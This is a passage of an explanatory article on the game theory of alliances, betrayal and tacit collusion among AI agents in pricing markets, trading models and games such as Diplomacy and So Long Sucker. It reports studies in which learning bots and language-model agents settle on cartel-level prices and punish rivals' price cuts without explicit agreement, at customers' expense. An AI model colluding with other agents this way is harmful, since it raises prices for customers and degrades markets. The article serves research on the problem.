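# Alliances, betrayal and collusion among competing AI agents in markets and strategy games

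## How trading bots and game-playing bots compete and cooperate

A pricing or trading bot sets prices or places orders for a firm or an investor. A game-playing bot chooses the moves for one side in a strategy game. Designers usually give each bot a selfish goal, such as profit or territory, and its rivals have the same goal. But two sellers that both keep prices high earn more than two that undercut each other, and two allied players can take territory that neither could take alone. Game theorists call such situations mixed-motive games because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

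Hotels and airlines have used revenue-management software for decades, and online marketplaces later spread pricing programs to ordinary sellers. By 2015, over a third of the vendors in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The programs have since become more varied and now fall into roughly three kinds.

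### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models

The simplest bots follow fixed rules that a person wrote. A seller's program might charge whatever the rival charged in the previous round, a rule that game theorists call tit-for-tat. Anyone who can read the program can work out how it will respond to a price cut.

Learning algorithms start with a goal and little else. Much of the research on pricing uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation. Calvano and colleagues gave each of two sellers 15 possible prices and a memory of both prices from the previous round, which makes 225 situations and a table of 3,375 estimates. After every round the program corrects one entry:

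new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the situation that follows)

The learning rate α sets how much one round's experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts relative to this one. The program mostly picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to test prices it has rarely tried. Learning is slow because only one entry changes per round. In one typical configuration, behaviour settled after 850,000 rounds on average.

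*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that Q-learning is too slow for a live market, so a firm would more plausibly train the bot in advance and then let it run. The rule a trained bot follows can be very simple. The Q-learning bot in the paper's experiment charges the monopoly price if both sellers did so in the previous round, and returns to it after a round in which both charged the competitive price. A programmer could have written the same rule by hand, so a rival may be unable to tell a bot that has stopped learning from one with fixed rules.

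A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a program prompts repeatedly to choose the next price, order or move. It needs no training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told their agents in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. They did not reveal how demand worked and gave no advice on how to treat competitors. After each round, an agent saw all the prices and its own sales, then set its next price. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the firms already using generative AI for pricing. The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can tell by inspecting the model how it will respond to a price cut, so researchers have to run it and observe what it does.

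### Two sellers and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs $1 to supply. Customers buy from one seller or the other, or from neither, and a seller's share falls smoothly as its price rises above its rival's. This is the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated and that many later experiments reuse. To keep things simple, let each seller choose between only two prices, $1.473 and $1.925. With 1,000 potential customers, their demand formula gives these profits per round:

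| | Rival charges $1.473 | Rival charges $1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $1.473** | seller $223, rival $223 | seller $368, rival $118 |
| **Seller charges $1.925** | seller $118, rival $368 | seller $337, rival $337 |

A seller earns more by charging the low price whatever the rival does: $368 instead of $337 if the rival charges the high price, and $223 instead of $118 if the rival charges the low one. If both sellers follow this reasoning, each earns $223, when each could have earned $337 by charging the high price together. The table has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both are worse off than if they had kept silent. A game has this structure when T > R > P > S, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's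 Dilemma* (1997). T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone (here $368), R the reward for joint cooperation ($337), P the punishment for joint defection ($223) and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone ($118).

When both sellers charge the low price, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. The two prices in the table come from the full game, in which sellers can charge any price. In that game, $1.473 is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round (the competitive level), and $1.925 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit (the cartel level). Economists call prices and profits above the competitive level supracompetitive.

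The example so far covers a single round, but sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose both charge the high price, and each will switch to the low price for good if the other undercuts. A seller that undercuts earns $368 instead of $337 in that round, a gain of $31. In every later round it earns $223 instead of $337, a loss of $114. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value that Calvano and colleagues used, the first of those losses alone is worth $108 today, so undercutting loses money. With a discount factor of 0.2, all the future losses together are worth only $28.50, so undercutting pays. How patient sellers must be to keep prices high depends on the market and on how harshly rivals respond.

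The idea goes back to the first experiment on the game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row. The players did not defect in every round, as the equilibrium requires. In comments on a draft of the report, John Nash distinguished games with a known number of rounds from games without one. If everyone knows which round is the last, neither player can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Nash doubted that people would reason back through a hundred moves. Without a known last round, this reasoning cannot start, and the threat to defect forever after one defection can support cooperation as an equilibrium. Nash also noted that discounting the future is equivalent to a fixed chance, after each round, that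 the game stops.

In tacit collusion, sellers restrain competition without any agreement because rivals would punish any seller that competed harder. A seller deviates when it cuts its price below the cartel level to take a larger share of the market. Rivals enforce the cartel level by responding in a way that makes the deviation unprofitable.

### An index from competition to cartel

Real and simulated sellers often end up somewhere between the two benchmark prices. Researchers therefore report where an outcome lies on a scale on which 0 is the competitive level and 1 the cartel level:

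index = (observed price − competitive price) / (cartel price − competitive price)

If both sellers charge $1.81, the index is (1.81 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.75. Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports an average of about 0.3, which means that the simulated sellers captured roughly 30% of the extra profit that a cartel would make.

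The price index and the profit index can differ a good deal. At a price of $1.81, each seller earns about $328 per 1,000 customers, so the profit index is 0.92 while the price index is 0.75. Profit hardly changes near the cartel price, so sellers can charge well below it and still collect most of the extra profit. Above the cartel price, the price index rises past 1 while profit falls.

The index also doesn't show how the sellers arrived at their prices. A bot that misjudges its market may keep charging $1.81 and never react to a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, insist on separating the outcome from its enforcement because the index would be the same whether or not any seller was ready to punish a price cut.

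### Traders and the market maker

Financial traders compete with orders instead of posted prices, and holding back means trading less. The standard model comes from the economist Albert Kyle, who published it in 1985. In each round an asset has a true value that only a few informed traders know. They send in orders to buy or sell. Noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the value, add random orders of their own. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only the total and cannot tell who knows something. Heavy net buying is more likely when the asset is worth more than people expected, so the market maker raises the price in proportion:

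p = λy

Here y is the total order flow (buying minus selling), p is the price relative to the asset's expected value, and λ is the price impact, or how far an order moves the price. If the asset is worth v more than expected, an informed trader who buys x units earns (v − p)x. A larger order buys more units but raises the price of all of them.

Tran and Yu use a version with two informed traders, in which each unit of net buying raises the price by about 47 cents. If the asset is worth $1 more than expected, each trader buys 0.71 units at the competitive level, the price rises by 67 cents on average, and each earns about 24 cents. At the cartel level, each buys only 0.53 units, the price rises by 50 cents, and each earns about 27 cents, an eighth more. As is usual in cartels, each trader is tempted to cheat. A trader who moves up to 0.80 units while the other stays at 0.53 earns 30 cents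 and leaves the other with 20.

### Why a third player matters, and how Diplomacy works

Chess and Go offer no such common gain. They are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's win is the other's loss, so the players never both prefer one outcome to another and have nothing to make a deal about. Each side also has a strategy that guarantees it a certain result whatever the opponent does, so in principle it need not care who the opponent is.

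A third player can give two players a reason to cooperate, even if total gains and losses still cancel out. Three players who split 12 chips evenly get 4 each, but two who combine against the third can get 6 each. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that AI research built on two-player contests misses alliances like these, including the "alliance dilemma", in which partners would gain together but have reason to desert each other.

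Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, is built around such partnerships. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres, and each power can maintain as many armies and fleets as it controls centres. The first player to control 18 centres wins. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the survivors may also agree to share a draw. The only random element is the assignment of countries to players.

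Before each turn the players talk, in private if they like, and may promise anything. Then each secretly writes an order for every unit, and all reveal their orders at once. All units are equally strong, so an army can dislodge another only with support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. If a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy without support, the strengths are equal and neither army moves. If a second French army in Gascony supports the attack, the French outnumber the Germans two to one and the German army must retreat.

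The supporting unit may belong to another player, which makes allies both valuable and dangerous. A support order counts only if it matches the move the supported unit makes, so allies have to share their plans, and an ally who knows the plan also knows which provinces will be empty. The rules give an example of bad faith in which Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay, which blocks the German army that was due to move in and the fleet behind it.

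Promises in Diplomacy are what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. They can still influence play, because an offer of support is believable when both sides would benefit from it. An alliance is an understanding to help or spare each other against the rest, and this shared interest can sustain it for years of game time. Betrayal means breaking the understanding while the ally still relies on it. The temptation to do so tends to arise eventually, because only one power can reach 18 centres and a player who wants an outright win "must eventually stand alone", as Renegade Game Studios put it.

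Bots now play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation. Meta's Cicero negotiates with people, and in *AI Diplomacy*, a version that the online publication Every built for language models, each power may send up to five private or public messages before it submits its orders.

### Who bears the cost

Alliances are a legitimate part of Diplomacy. The players they harm accepted the same rules and could have made either partner a better offer. Sellers that collude gain at the expense of customers, who have no part in the negotiations. In the pricing example, about 943 of the 1,000 customers buy at the competitive price, but only 730 buy at the cartel price, which is 45 cents higher.

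The harm from restraint among traders is harder to see. In the trading example, the price moves 50 cents towards the true value instead of 67, so everyone else who relies on that price learns less from it. A presentation published by the European Central Bank (ECB) describes the same effect in simulations of self-taught trading bots. It also describes lower liquidity, which makes it harder for others to trade without moving the price. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note, but bots that reach the cartel level without exchanging messages may never have made one.

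## Game theory of alliances when only one player can win

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must divide 12 chips by majority vote, so any two of them can outvote the third. Ann and Ben reject an equal split and vote for 6 each, with nothing for Cal. Cal then offers Ben 7 chips and keeps 5, and Ben gains by accepting. Ann responds by offering Cal 6 and keeping 6. Both of them gain, but Ben gets nothing, so he makes the next offer.

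No cleverer split would end the bidding. Let a, b and c be the three shares. Ann and Ben could take the whole pot by voting together, so they will leave a split alone only if it already gives them the whole pot between them. The same holds for the other two pairs:

a + b ≥ 12

b + c ≥ 12

a + c ≥ 12

Adding the three lines gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 36, so satisfying every pair would take 18 chips, but the players have only 12. Game theorists call the set of splits that no group can overturn the core, and in this game it is empty. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, credits the name to Lloyd Shapley, a fellow student, and traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth's work of 1881.

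If two players could secure only 8 chips on their own, and the other 4 appeared only when all three agreed, the equal split would be stable because every pair would already have its 8. In a zero-sum game, whatever one group fails to secure goes to the players outside it, so the amounts that the group and everyone else can secure add up to the whole pot. A stable split must give each side at least what it could secure, so each side gets exactly that amount. This is true of single players as well as pairs, so if a stable split exists, a pair can secure only what its members could secure separately. Therefore, if any alliance gains by forming, and its members can divide the winnings freely, no split is stable and the core is empty.

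Ben leaves Ann because Cal makes a better offer, but nobody breaks a promise. The split takes effect once two players have voted for it. In most strategy games, the allies have to carry out the deal themselves, which gives them another reason to fall out.

### The alliance dilemma

Hughes and colleagues isolate that problem by holding one player's strategy fixed. The other two are then left with a two-player game, which has the same four payoffs (R, S, T and P) as the prisoner's dilemma. The two players face an alliance dilemma if these conditions hold:

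- R > P, so they do better by cooperating than by both defecting.
- R > S, so a player does better in a working alliance than as the victim of a defector.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), so at least one motive pulls a player away from cooperation.

A prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, while an alliance dilemma needs only one of them.

Two small games show the two motives separately. In each, three players choose 0 or 1 at the same time and compete for a prize worth 1. If all three choose the same number, they get 1/3 each. In Matching, a player who differs from the other two gets nothing, and the other two get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, a player who differs takes the whole prize. Suppose the players are Ann, Ben and Cal, and Cal always chooses 0. In Matching, Ann and Ben cooperate by both choosing 1, which leaves Cal with nothing. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by both choosing 0,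 which stops Cal from taking the whole prize.

| Payoff to a player | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| R: both cooperate | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| S: cooperates alone | 0 | 0 |
| T: defects alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| P: both defect | 1/3 | 0 |

Matching has no greed, since a defector gets the same 1/2 as a loyal ally. But Ann gets nothing if she chooses 1 and Ben does not, so fear alone creates the dilemma. Odd One Out has greed without fear, because a defector can take the whole prize, and a player whose ally defects gets nothing whether or not they defect too.

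Hughes and colleagues let two simulated learners play each game against a stubborn third player. Each learner shifted its probabilities towards whichever action raised its own reward. In Matching, both ended up copying the stubborn player and earned 1/3 each, although they could have earned 1/2 each. This happened from every starting point except full cooperation. The reason is that if Ben chooses 1 with probability y, Ann expects y/2 from choosing 1 and y/2 + (1 − y)/3 from choosing 0. Choosing 0 is better by (1 − y)/3, so any chance that Ben will choose 0 pushes Ann away from the alliance. As she becomes less likely to choose 1, Ben has more reason to choose 0 as well.

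The learners did even worse in Odd One Out. They tended towards never matching the stubborn player, who then took the whole prize. If each had matched that player three-quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8 each. Taking turns to be the odd one out would have earned them an average of 1/2 each, but they had no way to plan this. Each adjusted to the other's current behaviour without allowing for how its own behaviour would affect what the other learned.

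Hughes and colleagues measured how common such dilemmas are by generating 1,000 three-player games of this form, with random payoffs for the odd one out. They gave the stubborn player 11 possible strategies, from always choosing one number to always choosing the other. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies put the other two players in a dilemma. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable. The sample included only symmetric, single-round games with two actions, so the result can't be used to estimate how common dilemmas are in a game like Diplomacy.

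### Gifts, contracts and the last turn

Hughes and colleagues designed a longer game, Gifting, in which allies have time to help each other. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn a player must give one of its original chips to a rival or throw it away, and after 15 turns the player with the most chips wins. Players who tie for the lead share a prize of 1. If everyone throws everything away, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. If two players trade chips with each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

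Knowing which turn is last undermines the trade. The last player to move has one chip left, and giving it to another player can only help a rival, so the last player throws it away whatever happened earlier. The player who moves just before can therefore expect nothing in return for a gift, and also throws its chip away. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length.

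Self-interested learners reached the same outcome by trial and error. In training they soon stopped giving chips, and the games ended in three-way draws. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a bot that copied the behaviour of another, the copied learner began to give chips, and it shared the win with the bot. So the learners could benefit from a partner that reliably returned favours, but they did not learn to return favours reliably themselves.

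Hughes and colleagues then added contracts. On every turn, each agent could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two offers matched, the software allowed only the promised actions, so neither agent could break the deal. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shared the win, while a third agent that couldn't got nothing. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners, and their rewards rose and fell during training. In 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

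Agents don't need to trust each other when a contract makes cheating impossible. In a milder version, agents could break a contract but lost 1 point if they had not kept it within six turns. Winning alone was also worth 1 point, so an agent could never gain by breaking a contract. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and broke most contracts by accident, so they learned not to sign. The researchers therefore made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time. The agents first signed agreements not to give chips, then discovered trading, and eventually two of them would share the win while the third got nothing. They gave fewer chips than under the unbreakable contracts, probably because some agents still broke their contracts.

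Both versions depend on an outside enforcer. Hughes and colleagues leave open how contracts could arise among learners without one, though later Diplomacy bots could punish broken promises themselves.

### So Long Sucker

Around 1950 a group of game theorists at Princeton invented a parlour game in which players can make any deal they like and nothing enforces it. Hausner, Nash and colleagues (1964), in *So Long Sucker*, later published the rules, and researchers now use the game to test language models. Four players start with seven chips each, in four colours. The main rules are:

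- A move consists of placing one chip on the table, either by itself or on top of a pile.
- The player who has just moved decides who goes next, but may choose only someone whose colour is not in the pile just played on. If all four colours are in it, the turn goes to the player whose latest chip lies deepest.
- Two chips of the same colour in a row capture the pile for that colour's player, who removes one chip from the game, keeps the rest and moves next.
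- Captured chips of other colours are prisoners. Their holder may play them, destroy them or give them away at any time.
- A player who gets the turn with no chips is out, unless someone donates a prisoner. The last survivor wins.

Players bargain only at the table, where everyone can hear them. They may agree to anything, and the rules set no penalty for breaking an agreement.

The turn order makes allies necessary. A player who puts down a chip of their own colour without making a capture can't move next, and the next player can cover the chip. To capture the pile, the first player needs someone to leave that chip alone and pass the turn back. *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) gives an example in which Yellow is short of chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty spot and hand over the turn. In return, Red promises to capture a pile and give Yellow the yellow chip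 inside it. Yellow has to act first and will be eliminated if Red breaks the promise.

Shubik remembers that players had to form coalitions to win and double-cross a partner at some point. The published rules are more cautious, stating that temporary agreements are usually not enough and that reneging "may be to the advantage of a player". The cautious wording seems to fit the game better. Every alliance has to end because only one player can survive, but two allies could in principle eliminate the others, declare their agreement over and then fight each other without betrayal.

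An honest ending is hard to reach because one ally can often see that they would lose the final. De Carufel and Jerade worked out exactly who wins when two players remain and only their own two colours are in play. On an empty table, the player to move wins if they hold more chips of their own colour than the opponent holds of theirs. A tie goes to the opponent. If there are piles, each player also counts their own chips in any pile of two or more with their colour on top, but the player to move can first cover the opponent's most valuable such pile. An ally who expects to lose this count has good reason to switch sides while there is still a third player to join, and a partner who expects the switch has reason to betray them first. In an ordinary game, the last two players may still hold prisoners of the eliminated colours, and De Carufel and Jerade leave those endings unsolved.

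In one early game, John Nash double-crossed John McCarthy, later a pioneer of artificial intelligence. McCarthy was so angry that he spent his few remaining moves punishing Nash, who objected that McCarthy could have predicted the betrayal with an easy calculation. The group gave the name "McCarthy's revenge rule" to this response, in which a player who loses because of a double-cross tries to make the double-crosser lose too. Such revenge gains the avenger nothing in that game, but it may be riskier to betray a player known for it. Shubik wrote that game theory still had no adequate formal account of revenge.

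### When a promise is worth something

Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that talking doesn't generally lead players to an efficient outcome, but that players should sometimes believe what they are told even when the talk itself has no direct effect on payoffs. Both claims contradict common views among economists. A promise is more credible if the speaker would still want to keep it once the listener believes it.

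By that test, talk could help in Matching. If Ann believes that Ben will choose 1, she can safely choose 1 as well, and neither can gain by switching. In Odd One Out, a promise that both will choose 0 fails the test, because whoever breaks it takes the whole prize. A promise to take turns does better, because the player whose turn it is to hold back would get nothing by breaking it, since the stubborn player would then win. But each ally would like to win first, and talk may not settle who does. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed a similar conflict between firms considering entering a market with room for only one. Talk helped them coordinate, but he showed that it could not do so completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

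Reputation can support promises that fail the test. De Carufel and Jerade note that betrayal may be worthwhile against people one will meet only once, but a reputation for trustworthiness matters among people who meet repeatedly. The payoffs in Gifting give a sense of how much players must value future games. Suppose two allies share the win in game after game, each earning 1/2 each time. One could accept a gift, return nothing and win alone, earning 1. If the alliance then collapses into three-way draws, the betrayer earns 1/6 less in every later game, and betrayal brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least 3/4. If the victim instead teams up with the third player permanently, the betrayer earns nothing from then on, and a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to remove the gain.

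The calculation assumes that players recognise each other from one game to the next and don't know which game will be their last. If they do know, the alliance unravels from the last game back to the first, as it does within Gifting. Anonymity is just as damaging, because a betrayer can start again with new partners. Within a single game, a betrayal can be punished only before someone wins. If the betrayal itself wins the game, the victim has no move left, so only the prospect of later games can deter it.

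### Which alliance forms, and when it breaks

An empty core rules out a permanent settlement but doesn't predict who will end up with whom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* founded the field, tried to narrow the possibilities by looking for sets of plausible splits. In what they called a stable set, no group has both the power and the incentive to replace one split in the set with another, but for every split outside the set, some group can and would replace it with one inside. For the 12 chips, one stable set consists of the three splits in which two players take 6 each. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one player, who cannot impose it alone. Any other split leaves two players with fewer than 6 chips, and they can vote for 6 each.

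This is only one of the game's many stable sets, so it doesn't amount to a prediction that some unspecified pair will form and share equally. In other stable sets, one player receives a fixed number of chips, which can be any number below 6, while the other two divide the rest in every possible way. Since someone always gets fewer than 6, every split of the pot belongs to at least one stable set, and the theory rules out none of them. Nash and Shapley complained that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was weak at predicting what players would do.

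A later idea, the bargaining set, gives a single answer for the same game. A player objects to a split by offering a second player more to drop the third. The objection fails if the third player can match that offer and still get at least their original share. Under an equal split, Ann might offer Ben 5 chips to drop Cal, keeping 7 for herself. Cal can offer Ben the same 5 and still come out ahead, so Ann's objection fails. Only the equal split survives every such objection, which would mean that no pair shuts out the third player. Two reasonable accounts of bargaining therefore disagree about whether an alliance forms.

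The best time to betray an ally is even harder to determine. In passages that Shubik quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern called their theory "thoroughly static" and expected a theory of change to require much deeper knowledge of how players behave away from equilibrium. The game So Long Sucker would be a natural one for studying this timing, but the choice arises while at least three players remain, and De Carufel and Jerade solved only positions with two. They suspect that three-player positions may need different mathematical tools.

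## Game theory of collusion among sellers and traders

Two sellers can share a market indefinitely, unlike allies in So Long Sucker, where only one player can survive. Each seller therefore weighs one round of extra profit from a price cut against the profit it would lose in later rounds. Collusion lasts only if both are patient enough for the later loss to outweigh the immediate gain.

### The patience threshold

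Suppose every seller charges the cartel price until someone undercuts, after which all of them charge the competitive price for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let C be a seller's profit per round while collusion lasts, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit per round under competition. With a discount factor of δ, receiving C in every round from now on is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A seller that undercuts now gets D once and N in every later round. It therefore prefers to keep colluding, or is at least indifferent, if

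C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the patience threshold:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to two sellers that may differ in patience. Both sellers must reach the threshold for collusion to last, so one impatient seller is enough to end it. The researchers then test this prediction with language models.

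In the earlier example with two prices, D is $368, C is $337 and N is $223, so the threshold is 31/145, or about 0.21. A seller that can charge any price can cheat more profitably by cutting its price to about $1.66 and earning about $412, which raises the threshold to roughly 0.4.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts with sellers that offer identical goods at the same cost. Customers all buy from the cheapest seller, so competition drives the price down to cost and profits to zero. If n sellers collude, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit, but one that undercuts the others by a cent gets almost all of it until they respond. Collusion is therefore sustainable only if the sellers' discount factor, the weight they give next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 1/2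 with two sellers, 2/3 with three and 4/5 with five. It rises because each seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks, so each has less to lose and more to gain by undercutting.

Other features of the market shift the threshold too. Applying the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues to two sellers gives these examples:

| Market with two sellers of identical goods | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
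|---|---|
| Equal shares, steady demand | 0.50 |
| The smaller seller has 30% of the market | 0.70 |
| Prices stay fixed for seven rounds at a time | 0.91 |
| A newcomer wipes out the profit in one future round in five, on average | 0.56 |
| Demand in each round is 50% above or below average, at random | 0.60 |
| Demand grows by 5% per round | 0.48 |

Fluctuating demand makes collusion harder because undercutting a rival is most profitable in a boom, while the punishment comes in later rounds, when demand is only average. Locking prices in place has a much larger effect, because a seller that undercuts its rival keeps the whole market for seven rounds before the rival can respond.

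Pricing bots can respond within a day. If sellers discount the future only because of interest, five of them can collude as long as the interest rate between price changes is at most 25%. Daily interest is far below 1%, so impatience alone would rarely stop firms from colluding if their bots reprice every day. However, a learning bot uses whatever discount factor its designer chose.

Sellers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A return to the competitive price meets this condition because no seller gains by charging something else while the others charge that price. A price war below the competitive level would hurt a cheater more, but it would also cost the punishers money, so they need a reason to go through with it, such as a return to high prices afterwards.

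And rivals have to notice the price cut. If they notice it only with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the two-price example, it rises from 0.21 to 0.73 if rivals notice only one price cut in ten. This version assumes that sellers can miss a price cut but never wrongly suspect a loyal partner, though in financial markets they could easily make both mistakes.

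### Kyle's market with one trader and with two

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) uses the original form of the trading model, with a single informed trader, to study how private information reaches prices. The market maker sets the price equal to the best estimate of the asset's value given the total order flow, and so breaks even on average. The informed trader profits at the expense of the noise traders, whose orders make the informed trader's orders harder to detect.

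In equilibrium, the trader buys βv units, where v is again the asset's value relative to expectations, and the market maker sets a price impact of λ. The trader's intensity, β, measures how aggressively the trader uses the information. If σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order and σᵥ that of the asset's value, then

β = σᵤ/σᵥ

λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

If noise trading doubles, the informed trader trades twice as much and earns twice as much, because each unit moves the price half as far. Prices remain as informative as before. In a single round of trading, they remove half of the uncertainty about the asset's value, measured by variance.

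Tran and Yu add a second informed trader and set σᵤ/σᵥ, which they call market depth, to 1. A lone trader would have an intensity of 1 in this market. With two, the first trader's average profit is

(v − λ(x₁ + x₂))x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two orders. This profit is highest when v − λx₂ − 2λx₁ = 0. Both traders solve the same problem, so each orders v/(3λ). A market maker who expects such orders sets λ to √2/3, or about 0.47, which makes each trader's intensity 0.71.

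Now let the two traders form a cartel while the market maker keeps λ at that competitive value. Their joint profit is highest when they order v/(2λ) in total, or v/(4λ) each. If one sticks to this amount, the other does best by ordering 3v/(8λ). These formulas give the figures quoted earlier for an asset worth $1 more than expected:

| | Trader's order | Trader's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1/(3λ) = 0.71 | 1/(9λ) = 23.6 cents |
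| Both keep to the cartel | 1/(4λ) = 0.53 | 1/(8λ) = 26.5 cents |
| One deviates from the cartel | 3/(8λ) = 0.80 | 9/(64λ) = 29.8 cents |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. In the patience threshold λ cancels out:

(9/64 − 1/8) / (9/64 − 1/9) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53

Two traders need slightly more patience to sustain collusion than two sellers of identical goods. A third trader raises the threshold only to 4/7 (about 0.57), compared with 2/3 for three such sellers.

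Keeping λ fixed simplifies the calculation, but it also means that the market maker never learns of the cartel. The cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker, who loses about 6 cents per round on average if σᵥ is $1. A market maker who knew about the cartel would raise λ to 0.5. The traders would then cut their intensity to 0.50 each, and their gain over competition would shrink from 12.5% to about 6% and come from the noise traders instead.

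The threshold of 9/17 also applies only if each trader sees the other's orders. If they see only the total, then when the asset is worth $1 more than expected, a deviating trader adds 0.27 units to an order flow whose random part has a standard deviation of 1. Even if the partner cheated in every such round, the average excess would take about 57 rounds to reach two standard errors, so a trader who waited for that much evidence would give a cheater plenty of time to profit.

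### Price wars that nobody deserves

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive when its members can't be sure whether one of them has cheated. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not the other firms' output. The price falls if someone overproduces, but also if demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger price. They then produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the price, before restricting output again.

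A firm that produces more than its share earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger for a price war and the war's length are well chosen, these two effects balance and no firm cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though every firm can work out that its rivals have not cheated.

The firms return to competitive output when prices are low because, if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risk and would start to do so. Once the others have returned to competitive output, no single firm gains by restricting its own.

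A version that Ivaldi and colleagues take from the economist Jean Tirole, one of the report's authors, makes it possible to calculate how long the price wars must be. Two sellers of identical goods each see only their own sales. In some rounds demand vanishes, and a seller with no customers can't tell whether this has happened or its rival has undercut it. The sellers therefore charge cost for T rounds after any round in which one of them sells nothing. If demand vanishes with probability μ, collusion can last if

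2(1 − μ)δ − (1 − 2μ)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1

At a discount factor of 0.95, two-round price wars are enough to deter cheating if demand vanishes in 10% of rounds, and the sellers then spend about a sixth of all rounds in price wars. If demand vanishes in 40% of rounds, the price wars must last six rounds. Above about 47%, even a permanent price war is too weak a deterrent, because a seller that keeps to the agreed price expects a price war soon anyway.

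Green and Porter showed that repeated price wars could come from a cartel that was working as intended. Economists had often read them as a sign that the cartel kept falling apart, and some had concluded that regulators didn't need to step in. Green and Porter considered American rail freight in the 1880s a plausible example of such a working cartel. Porter's estimates for that industry roughly match one ten-week price war a year.

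The firms' strategy is complicated enough that Green and Porter thought it natural to assume an explicit agreement, although firms could in principle arrive at it without one. Learning algorithms would have to find it by trial and error. According to Tran and Yu, the simulated traders of Dou, Goldstein and Ji punished in this way when noise was low, but a learning bias explained their restraint when noise was high.

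### What the folk theorem leaves open

The grim trigger can sustain many outcomes besides the cartel price. Suppose players can see all past moves and the game has no known end. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than the competitive payoff can result from some equilibrium of the repeated game. This is a version of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the original in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Stronger versions cover any achievable combination that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on them.

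In the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, the discount factor is 0.95, well above the roughly 0.4 that two sellers need to sustain the cartel price of $1.925. They could also sustain $1.60 or any other common price between the competitive and cartel levels, or take turns being the cheaper seller. Charging the competitive price of $1.473 in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

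So a discount factor above the threshold makes collusion possible without making it likely. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Ivaldi and colleagues made the same point about human firms two decades earlier, adding that economists know little about how an industry settles on a particular equilibrium. For learning bots, the outcome depends on the learning rule, which can also lead them to high prices without any plan to punish rivals who deviate.

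### Two kinds of regret

Many learning rules are designed to keep regret low. Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned by pricing differently, given the prices its rivals actually charged.

- External regret compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price, used in every round.
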